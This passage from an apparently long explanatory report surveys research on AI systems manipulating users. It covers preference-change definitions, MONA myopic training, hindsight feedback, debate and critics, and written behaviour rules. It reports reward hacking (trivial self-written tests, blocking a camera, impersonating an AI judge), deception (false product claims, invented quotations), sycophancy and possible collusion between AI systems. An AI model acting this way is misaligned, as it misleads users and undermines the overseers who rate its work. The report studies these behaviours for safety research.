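A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob's numbers are wrong. If he dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Pettigrew proposes, more generally, taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. The difficulty is then how to choose the weights, and a person who reconsiders them at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

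### Preferences without the system

One baseline from the previous section is the preferences a person would have had without the system. Scoring by these preferences, rather than by the person's initial ones, allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it is hard to say why this baseline should have moral authority.

Advertising, friends, habit and other software also shape people, which weakens the argument that changes the system did not cause are more truly the person's own. If someone would have drifted into gambling without an assistant, that preference is no more their own than a healthier one the assistant helped them form. *Constructive Alignment* argues that interaction forms preferences and does not merely reveal them. If so, there may be no untouched set of preferences to go back to. The baseline therefore seems more useful for measuring what a system changed than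 for deciding what a person should want.

The baseline does not rule out unwanted influence either. Without the system, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the natural shifts reward also leads the system to push him into poetry. The constrained version in the table prevents this by forbidding any departure from how his preferences would have developed without the system, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, that leaves the system unable to do anything.

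### Preferences on reflection

Another answer is to serve what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. This could explain why Bob's new preferences should not count if he holds them only because he believes false stories. It could also explain why Diana's energised preferences perhaps should count. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is an ambitious version, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

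Nobody can interview a person in that condition. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that software could infer the answer from ordinary feedback, which mixes people's values with their moods, mistakes and biases. Designers would have to decide which of these to correct, and their own values could influence those decisions.

Even without an AI system's influence, it can be hard to tell whether a change in someone's decisions came from reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose later moral decisions took fewer features of each case into account. The later decisions should count for more if these people had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones should count for more if they had stopped considering all the information.

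*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution. They work if a person has stable underlying preferences and gradually discovers them, but informed preferences can also change through drift, choice or a transforming experience. A person who becomes a parent may have good reasons for their values both before and after, and more information would not necessarily settle which values should count.

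### Requiring agreement

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing which of a person's possible preferences should count. A plan passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state the system could bring about. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one for which no alternative would be rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another.

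This permits some useful influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But for Bob and Diana, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. The preferences a person would have in any reachable state can veto a plan, even if the system never intends to bring that state about. The preferences Bob would have as a conspiracy theorist could therefore block a helpful plan even if he never became one.

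Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They assumed that designers already know every reward function and how people change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

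### A tutor that changes tastes

Consider an invented reading tutor whose purpose, like that of the maths software, is to change its students. One student likes thrillers and, left alone, would go on reading them. She scores a thriller at 6 and a difficult novel at 2. If the tutor explains one difficult novel to her, she learns to appreciate such books, and from then on she scores thrillers at 5 and difficult novels at 9. Over three books, the totals are:

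| Preferences that count | Thrillers | Difficult novels | Difficult novels, if she asked to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, or without the tutor | 18 | 6 | 21 |
| At each step | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Final | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| All must agree | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |

In the last column, the student wants to broaden her taste, so she scores a difficult novel at 7 from the start. Every rule then favours teaching her, including the requirement that all her selves agree. Without that wish, her initial preferences and the baseline both favour leaving her with thrillers, even though she would later be glad of the lessons. Her reflective preferences might favour the novels, but she can hardly make an informed comparison before she has learned to read them.

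The conclusion therefore depends heavily on her request, and real students' requests are often vaguer. A student may ask for help with an essay and end up with different political views. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures wishes about being changed only indirectly, through scores for the system's actions. They suggest having reward functions score the change itself, so that a student could welcome new tastes in books but object to new political loyalties.

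Even a clear request does not determine which teaching methods the tutor may use, because shaming the student out of reading thrillers could produce the same final scores as explaining the novels well.

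## Does rewarding only one step at a time help?

Rewarding only one step at a time helps against manipulation that takes several steps to earn a reward, because developers train each action only on its immediate reward and not on the later rewards it leads to. This approach, known as myopic optimisation, does nothing to prevent flattery, guilt trips or other tricks that work immediately.

In the invented two-step example, a recommender trained on total clicks starts with narrow content to change the user's taste. A myopic recommender compares only the chances of an immediate click, 0.5 for varied content and 0.4 for narrow, so it shows varied content. This leaves the user's taste unchanged, so the recommender shows varied content again at the second step.

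Myopia protects the user here because changing their taste reduces clicks at first. If narrow content started with a click rate of 0.55, a myopic recommender would show it to get the first click and change the user's taste as a side effect.

A purely myopic system also never learns to prepare for anything. Maths software trained this way would set whichever exercise scored best today, even if a harder one would help the student more next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to avoid this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") by adding an overseer's opinion of each action to that action's immediate reward.

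The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward depends on at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. The recommender's plan is an example, since showing narrow content only once earns fewer clicks than never showing it. Single-step reward hacking needs just one action, such as flattering a user about their business plan.

David Lindner, a member of the team, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that he worries more about multi-step hacking in future systems. A system that plans over many steps has more ways to trick people and can move into situations they do not understand. Its early steps can also undermine the checks on its later ones.

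### Foresight from an overseer

Suppose a system is in situation sₜ at step t and has to choose an action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(sₜ, a) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ r(sₙ, aₙ)].

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(sₜ, a) + A(sₜ, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, n is the last step, and E is an average over the ways the later steps could turn out. The discount γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

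Both formulas take the future into account, but in different ways. Ordinary training uses trial and error to find actions that lead to reward later, and it reinforces them whether or not anyone understands why they work. Under MONA, an action gets credit for its later effects only if the overseer expects them and thinks they are good.

For example, suppose the narrow content is an introduction to jazz, and an overseer who thinks the user would benefit from it gives it an approval of 0.2. The content scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which beats 0.5, so the recommender shows it. If the narrow content is designed to provoke outrage, the overseer gives it no approval and its score stays at 0.4, whereas a recommender that used only total clicks would treat the two cases the same.

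The idea is older than MONA. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the actions their overseer would approve of rather than those they expect to bring about some outcome. Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a testable training method. In their method, approval can come from people's scores, a reward model, other AI systems or even something as slow as a research project, as long as it does not depend on observing what the action led to.

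Rating each step is not enough by itself. Some developers already do this, but if they then use ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards still affect earlier steps, so the system learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later.

### Which incentives disappear

Theorem 3.1 of the paper applies the graphical test for incentives to both kinds of training. Under ordinary training, the action at step t affects the current state, which affects the next one, and so on until the task ends at step n. Each state affects a reward, and all of these rewards count. The system therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step t to step n.

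Under MONA, only the rewards at step t count, so the system has no incentive to control the later states sₜ₊₁, …, sₙ or the later rewards rₜ₊₁, …, rₙ. It still has an incentive to control the current state (which in the diagram includes the action's immediate effect), the immediate reward and the approval.

This gives MONA an advantage over path-specific objectives. Designers do not have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, or estimate how those parts would have developed otherwise, because the system has no incentive to control any later state. But it also has no incentive to produce good later effects unless the overseer foresees them.

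The theorem concerns incentives and does not guarantee good behaviour. A myopic system can still take the first step of a hack by accident if that step happens to score well at the time, as with the narrow content that started at 0.55. Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a hack this way is much less dangerous than searching for one. They also could not prove that a shorter horizon always rules out more hacks, partly because looking further ahead does not always increase reward. In their small example decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

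### A model that writes its own tests

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment represents a case where a developer cannot check the work directly and relies on the system for part of the evaluation.

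The researchers used the same ratings for ordinary training and for MONA. The only difference was that under MONA, the program's score did not affect how the model learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

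The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

It is also unclear why MONA worked. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should reward it as much as a thorough one. When Filan raised this, Lindner replied that MONA at least gives the model no incentive to write trivial tests, and that the model probably wouldn't start out writing them. But he thought the main reason was probably that the rating model scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though the team had told it to judge correctness. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone.

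Lindner considers this preference realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The same rating model did not prevent the hack under ordinary training, so rewarding only one step at a time mattered. Still, MONA seems to work best when the first step of a bad plan looks at least slightly worse to the overseer than an honest step. That may not hold for a chatbot that spends several conversations winning a user's trust before exploiting it, because each friendly message could look fine to the overseer.

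### Blocking the camera

One experiment studied longer plans in a simulated 4×4 grid containing two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

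The researchers used the expected future reward of a policy that already did the task as intended as the approval. With this approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents that looked much further ahead learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking.

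They also trained neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the team's released data and adds a new experiment:

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

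The first two rows come from the original team's data, so they confirm what the team reported but don't independently repeat the training. For the third row, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple models. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions.

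The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MONA stays safe when the approval is imperfect and the agent is competent.

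In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced this habit with the intended behaviour, which suggests that the method changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

No human raters took part in these experiments. A system that gradually influences its raters' beliefs to get higher ratings later has the same kind of incentive as one that blocks a camera, and MONA should remove that incentive. But people may be harder to protect than a camera, since the system has to keep interacting with them.

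### Approval that depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training led a model to use applicants' nationality despite a penalty for mentioning it. MONA prevented this until the researchers based approval on outcomes.

One way to compute approval for each action is to let a fixed model finish the task from that point and use the final score. The system being trained can no longer coordinate an action with its own later actions, but it can learn which actions lead the fixed model to a high score. The reward therefore depends again on the action's later effects.

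Suppose the invented recommender's approval for the first item is the expected number of clicks on the second. Narrow content then gets an approval of 0.9 and varied content 0.5. The total scores are 1.3 and 1.0, exactly as in ordinary training, so the recommender goes back to changing the user's taste. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. This is useful if the reward is right, but it also means that MONA with this kind of approval offers no protection against a wrong reward.

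They describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might foresee that a manipulative action will score well and raise its price without telling anyone why.
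4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and approves the action according to the result. The system could then gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack without realising it.
5. The system finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The system finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the same values as ordinary training would.

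Feedback given after outcomes are known carries a similar risk if the system can influence those outcomes.

Heath thinks MONA is well suited in principle to recommenders that would otherwise shift users' tastes gradually. Heath sees the main difficulty as constructing an approval signal that captures real value to the user and not just engagement. An overseer who approves of jazz but not outrage has already decided which changes in taste are good for the user, so the question of whose preferences should count remains under MONA.

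### Tricks that work in one step

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. In the invented business-plan example, flattery still gets a higher reward than accuracy, because the rating comes immediately. MONA probably also would not have prevented the harmful therapy advice that Williams and colleagues observed, since those conversations had only one turn.

A system rewarded for each step by an overseer's approval still has an incentive to control that approval, and it could gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the system explain its actions may help an honest overseer judge them, but it also gives the system another chance to mislead.

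Making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately is a partial remedy. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for length discouraged this trick, and Lindner argues that single-step tricks are generally easier to notice and fix. But a chatbot's natural step is one message, which is enough to flatter someone or make them feel guilty.

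Designers can also let the system look a few steps ahead, which tends to make it more capable but gives it more opportunity to hack. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera required more boxes, agents could safely look further ahead. In practice, designers would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

### Plans that people do not understand

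MONA also discards good strategies if the overseer cannot see why they are good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rated each move would probably have discouraged that one.

In Go, the reward is for winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and people may not be able to tell which. How much designers lose by using MONA therefore depends on how far they trust the reward. In the programming experiment, the reward lost by using MONA had no value because it came from passing trivial tests.

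A system trained with MONA can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, a perfectly trained system earns at least as much reward as the expert. Even so, in 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They intended MONA mainly for much more capable systems, whose hacks people might not detect.

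Richard Ngo had objected to myopic training in 2020, partly because of its cost. A supervisor has to judge a speech from the draft, whereas ordinary training can wait for the audience's reaction. He also doubted that myopia makes training safer, since anyone can convert an approval function A into a reward for ordinary far-sighted training that favours the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ × max A(s′, a′)

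Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The subtraction cancels whatever the system would gain by reaching a situation where approval is easy to win. Ngo accepted that the equivalence fails if the system can tamper with the feedback. A far-sighted system would then seek situations with inflated feedback, while a myopic one would have no systematic reason to.

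Ngo argued that even a myopic system could manipulate its supervisor. Filan raised Ngo's example with Lindner. A system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. If the planned book contains propaganda for AI, the supervisor may be persuaded by the propaganda they imagine, or may notice only that the book will sell. Either way, they approve the paragraph and so reward the plan to manipulate them.

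A supervisor with only a vague idea of the rest of the book would not imagine the propaganda clearly enough to be persuaded by it. But Ngo thought such a supervisor could not train a very capable system. To reward a system for making the right bolt for a rocket, for instance, the supervisor would have to foresee what the rocket needs months later.

This objection seems strongest for systems meant to outperform their overseers. The MONA experiments show that rough approval can be enough for simple tasks, but they did not include tasks where a step's value depends on details nobody can foresee.

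### Goals that the reward did not teach

MONA changes only what training rewards. A model may already have goals or a character from earlier training, and it could pursue a manipulative plan that MONA never rewarded. Lindner agreed with Filan that the method mostly addresses bad behaviour that training itself encourages.

Approving far-sighted plans might even contribute to the problem. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training task. He says this also applies to training on short tasks if the purpose is to produce long-term planning, which describes MONA fairly well. For example, an overseer who approves a chatbot's steps towards a user's long-term health might also teach the chatbot to care about outcomes that no single step rewards.

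## Can feedback be made harder to win by manipulation?

Developers can make good feedback harder to win by manipulation, but in experiments so far, systems have usually still found some way to mislead whoever gives it. Tricks that work in a single answer are the hardest to deal with, and training one step at a time does not prevent them. In the invented business-plan example, flattery wins approval with probability 0.8 and accuracy with probability 0.6, so training will favour flattery until accuracy becomes the more likely to win approval. Developers can change who gives the feedback, when they give it, what help they get and what rules they apply.

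### Choosing who gives the feedback

Users know what they wanted from an answer, and they give feedback in large quantities at almost no cost. But they are also the people the answer influences, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the users it could exploit. Paid raters have no stake in a user's business plan, so flattery about it should raise their ratings less. But they often can't check the facts, and those in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training than before.

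Experts can check more, but their time is scarce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that human ratings are expensive and that developers typically collect them in advance. The ratings may then cover only an older version's answers, and not any tricks the current model has learned since.

Another AI model can rate answers cheaply and quickly, often by applying written rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback at Google DeepMind on difficult maths problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The reward came entirely from the judge's judgments, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

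The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Two simple changes made the results worse. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit it faster. When the model had to write its solution in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that AI judges given no examples were easy to exploit on maths problems.

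Using an AI judge removes some opportunities for flattery, such as praising a user's business plan, but the judge has weaknesses of its own. A model can learn to exploit them because training uses the same judge repeatedly. Some of the resulting tricks, such as an authoritative tone, would plausibly work on people too.

### Waiting for the outcome

An answer can also win approval by raising false hopes. A shopper who hears that a television has the feature they need may be delighted until it arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works as follows:

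1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A "world model", an AI model that predicts consequences, generates the outcome of that decision.
3. The rater sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and then gives a rating.
4. Training uses these ratings in the usual way.

The two kinds of feedback differ in whose prediction they depend on. If U is how well things turn out for the user, then

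immediate feedback estimates E[U], using what the person believes after the conversation;

hindsight feedback estimates E[U], using what the world model predicts.

The chatbot can change what the shopper believes, but developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort its predictions. The conversation still affects the rating through the shopper's decision, as it should if the chatbot's job is to give advice.

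Suppose a shopper needs an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. Using invented numbers, say the shopper would immediately approve of a false claim that one does with probability 0.8, and of the truth with probability 0.6. Once the shopper learns what they have bought, the probability for the false claim drops to 0.1, which is lower than for the truth.

Liang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model simulated the users, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings. In one shopping conversation, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two products had 8K screens, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

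They also scored how well shoppers did: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the full point for the cheapest. Satisfaction rose during training under both immediate and hindsight feedback, but this score rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot out of 5 after deciding, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirements:

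| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would not have noticed that one of them was misleading its customers.

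The benefit also extended beyond shopping, though it was small for sycophancy. On one measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667.

The experiment was fairly artificial. No people gave feedback during training, and participants chose from a short menu of questions and read replies prepared in advance. Those who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about the products, so feedback of this kind would reveal when a chatbot had sold someone the wrong television, but not when it had talked someone out of buying the right one. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a similar tactic, talking users out of bookings it could not make.

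Farquhar and colleagues object in the MONA paper that outcome-based approval can reward longer schemes that no rater understood, and the same objection applies to hindsight feedback. Suppose a chatbot advises a lonely user. If it suggests ringing a friend, the user approves with probability 0.7, both now and a month later. If it encourages the user to rely on it instead, the probability is 0.6 now but 0.9 in a month, because the user has become dependent. Collecting feedback after a month instead of immediately would therefore reward the chatbot for encouraging dependence.

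Liang and colleagues' argument is stronger when the outcome is a fact the system cannot change, such as a television's resolution, while Farquhar and colleagues' objection is stronger when the system can change the outcome in ways the rater would not recognise as harmful, or can change the person judging the outcome. Simulating the outcome keeps the system from tampering with real events during training. But if the simulator correctly predicted the lonely user's later gratitude, the chatbot would still be rewarded for causing it.

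Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences stay the same, so their mathematics does not cover that case. Developers could limit the risk by showing raters facts about what happened, such as whether the product worked, but not how the user came to feel about the chatbot.

### Helping the rater

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In a simpler version, one system gives an answer and another criticises it. In both cases, the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If a critic showed the business plan's owner that the sales forecast was impossible, approval of the flattering answer might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the accurate answer would then score higher.

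Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many experiments, they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human judges in an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

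Debate has helped people judge claims in two recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

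| Claims | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges in the debate group had more room to improve on science and technology, where the gain looks large, because they started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. They ended only a little above 50%. Voting seems to help more than discussion. When judges who had read a debate discussed it in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

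Confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, but those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, but this would discard nearly three-quarters of all judgements, and a manipulative system might learn to make people confident.

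AI judges benefited less reliably. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using panels of AI judges did not easily fix this. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

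Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these mixed results. They had AI judges decide whether stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems were correct, and a critic could agree or disagree with each answer. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

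Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for manipulation, because each acceptance rewards the model for a convincing mistake. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

### Training with a critic

A critic that helps a judge evaluate a finished model's answers may be less useful during training, when the model can adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to their maths experiment. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

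With the critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver no longer impersonated the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

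Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards lengthy arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a system trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way.

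They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. But the solver also relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, not just rational argument.

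A judge can also check claims in maths objectively. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from sycophantic or merely plausible ones. Advice about a business plan or a relationship is subjective in this way.

Ward and colleagues object that any form of help still leaves a path from the answer through the rater's beliefs to the reward, so the system can still have an incentive to influence those beliefs. It also gains an incentive to deceive the helper.

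This objection is correct, but a good critic can still lower approval of manipulative answers below approval of accurate ones. The objection therefore matters most for more capable systems, which may find misleading answers that still get approval after criticism.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that in simulated debates, the side trying to evade oversight did no better as its general ability rose, while the overseeing side did better as its own ability rose. This is encouraging if overseers keep pace. But Elasky and colleagues note that in all four of the paper's games, including debate, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

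Ward and colleagues also worry that a system and its helper could collude to manipulate the person. Kenton and colleagues' scoring gives no reward for this, since the two rewards always add up to 1 and one role can gain only at the other's expense. But the systems may still have other reasons to collude, especially when, as in this experiment, the same model plays both roles.

### Writing rules against manipulation

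Developers can also describe the behaviour they want and train a model to follow the description. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It permits evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

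The document also covers milder forms of influence, such as sycophancy and encouraging people to use or rely on Claude more than is good for them, which Claude should avoid. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for code need not learn to write it. This standard is close to serving people's reflective preferences and has the same difficulty, because the model has to guess what the person would endorse.

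These honesty rules apply to what Claude itself sincerely asserts. They don't prevent it from writing a persuasive essay on request or helping with research on manipulative tactics. Anthropic's rules on harm cover those tasks. Businesses that build products on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but may not have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that OpenAI wanted its models to act as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

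Rules of this kind can enter training in at least two ways. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. To create the data, a model writes examples of the desired behaviour, which the model in training learns to imitate. To rank responses, a judge compares possible answers against the rules, and training makes the preferred answers more likely.

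Ranking answers by written rules could reduce flattery. A judge told to check whether an answer misleads the user may rank the accurate verdict on the business plan higher, even if most users would not. But the rules affect training only through how the judge interprets them, so a model can learn to produce answers that seem to follow the rules without doing so. Written principles did not reliably help the AI judge that Williams and colleagues used to filter out harmful conversations.

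Anthropic mostly prefers explaining its reasons to imposing strict rules, because it believes that training even a narrow behaviour can affect a model's wider character. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person. But Anthropic acknowledges that good judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than obedience to a rule. An auditor can check whether a chatbot ever claims to be human, but will often have to argue about whether an appeal to emotion was "relevant".

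There is little direct evidence on how much these texts reduce manipulation. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that training is difficult and Claude may not always live up to the document. A proper test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training used the text. OpenAI published its revised Model Spec in February 2025, and in April it released the GPT-4o update that it then withdrew for sycophancy, which suggests that a written aim is not enough.

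Kenton and colleagues' experiment provides more controlled, though indirect, evidence of what happens when a rule and a reward conflict. They told the critic to be an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers gradually learned to ignore the instruction and reached similar peak accuracy. These were instructions in a prompt, and values instilled by training might hold up better, but a rule against manipulation is probably safest when breaking it does not increase the model's reward.

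## Can a system manipulate people without being rewarded for it?

A system can manipulate people even if its objective doesn't reward this. The manipulation may be a side effect of something the objective does reward. The system may also have learned manipulative behavior from its training text, or learned to cheat on unrelated tasks and come to behave the same way toward its users.

### Side effects

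Suppose the user in the invented recommender example initially prefers narrow content to varied content, and clicks narrow content with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The other probabilities stay the same, at 0.5 for varied content and 0.9 for narrow content once the user has seen it.

| First item | Second item | Ordinary score | Score with taste held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | 1.0 | 1.0 |
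| Varied | Narrow | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Narrow | Varied | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 1.5 | 1.2 |

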